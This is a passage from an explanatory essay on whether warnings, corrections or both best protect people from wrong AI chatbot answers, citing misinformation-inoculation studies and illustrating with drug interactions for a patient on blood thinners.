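People can read a wrong answer months after a lesson, so the lesson's effect has to last longer than that of a correction given in the same conversation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people, in which text and video lessons could remain effective for a month. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson prolonged its effect. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, a summary for animal advocates, reports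 that protection fades fairly quickly without reinforcement and that short videos worked as well as long ones.

These results concern misinformation in general. The experiments on AI errors mostly tested people within minutes, too soon to show any fading.

The importance of memory is consistent with evidence that corrections also fade partly because people forget them. A chatbot could easily deliver boosters by repeating a short lesson every few weeks or when a user first asks about medicines. But repeating it beside every answer would make it a disclaimer.

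### Warning, correcting or both

Researchers disagree about whether prebunking or later correction works better. Spearing and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations for inoculation and another that found 0.82 for corrections, but the two pooled different kinds of experiment. Tulin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found warnings less effective than debunking, and newer work that found the opposite. In the only direct comparison on an AI-written text, Spearing and colleagues did not detect a difference between the two, though combining them worked better than either alone.

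Warnings have an advantage outside experiments because they can reach people whose wrong answers nobody corrects. The table uses the best estimates from Spearing and colleagues' second experiment: 0.30 for the warning, 0.43 for the debunking and 0.76 for both. It assumes that everyone receives the warning.

| | Correction reaches everyone | Correction reaches one person in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 0.43 | 0.04 |
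| Warning only | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.35 |

If corrections rarely reach people, most of the combined benefit comes from the warning. But the estimate of the warning's effect is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. The table also leaves out any trust the warning takes away from right answers. Spearing and colleagues tested only a misleading article, so they could not measure whether their warning passage made people doubt accurate AI information.

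Adding a warning to a correction is therefore easiest to justify when wrong answers are common or dangerous and doubting a right one does little harm. This is true of drug interactions when the chatbot says a combination is safe. The woman could bleed if she believes a wrong "safe", while doubting a correct one would take her a few minutes on the phone to her pharmacist. The pharmacist could warn her when she collects the blood thinner, naming the common herbal products that interact with it and telling her to call before taking anything a chatbot has called safe.

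The same warning would be harmful if it led her to doubt a chatbot that told her to get urgent help for bleeding. A warning for patients like her should tell them to doubt reassuring answers and act on urgent ones.
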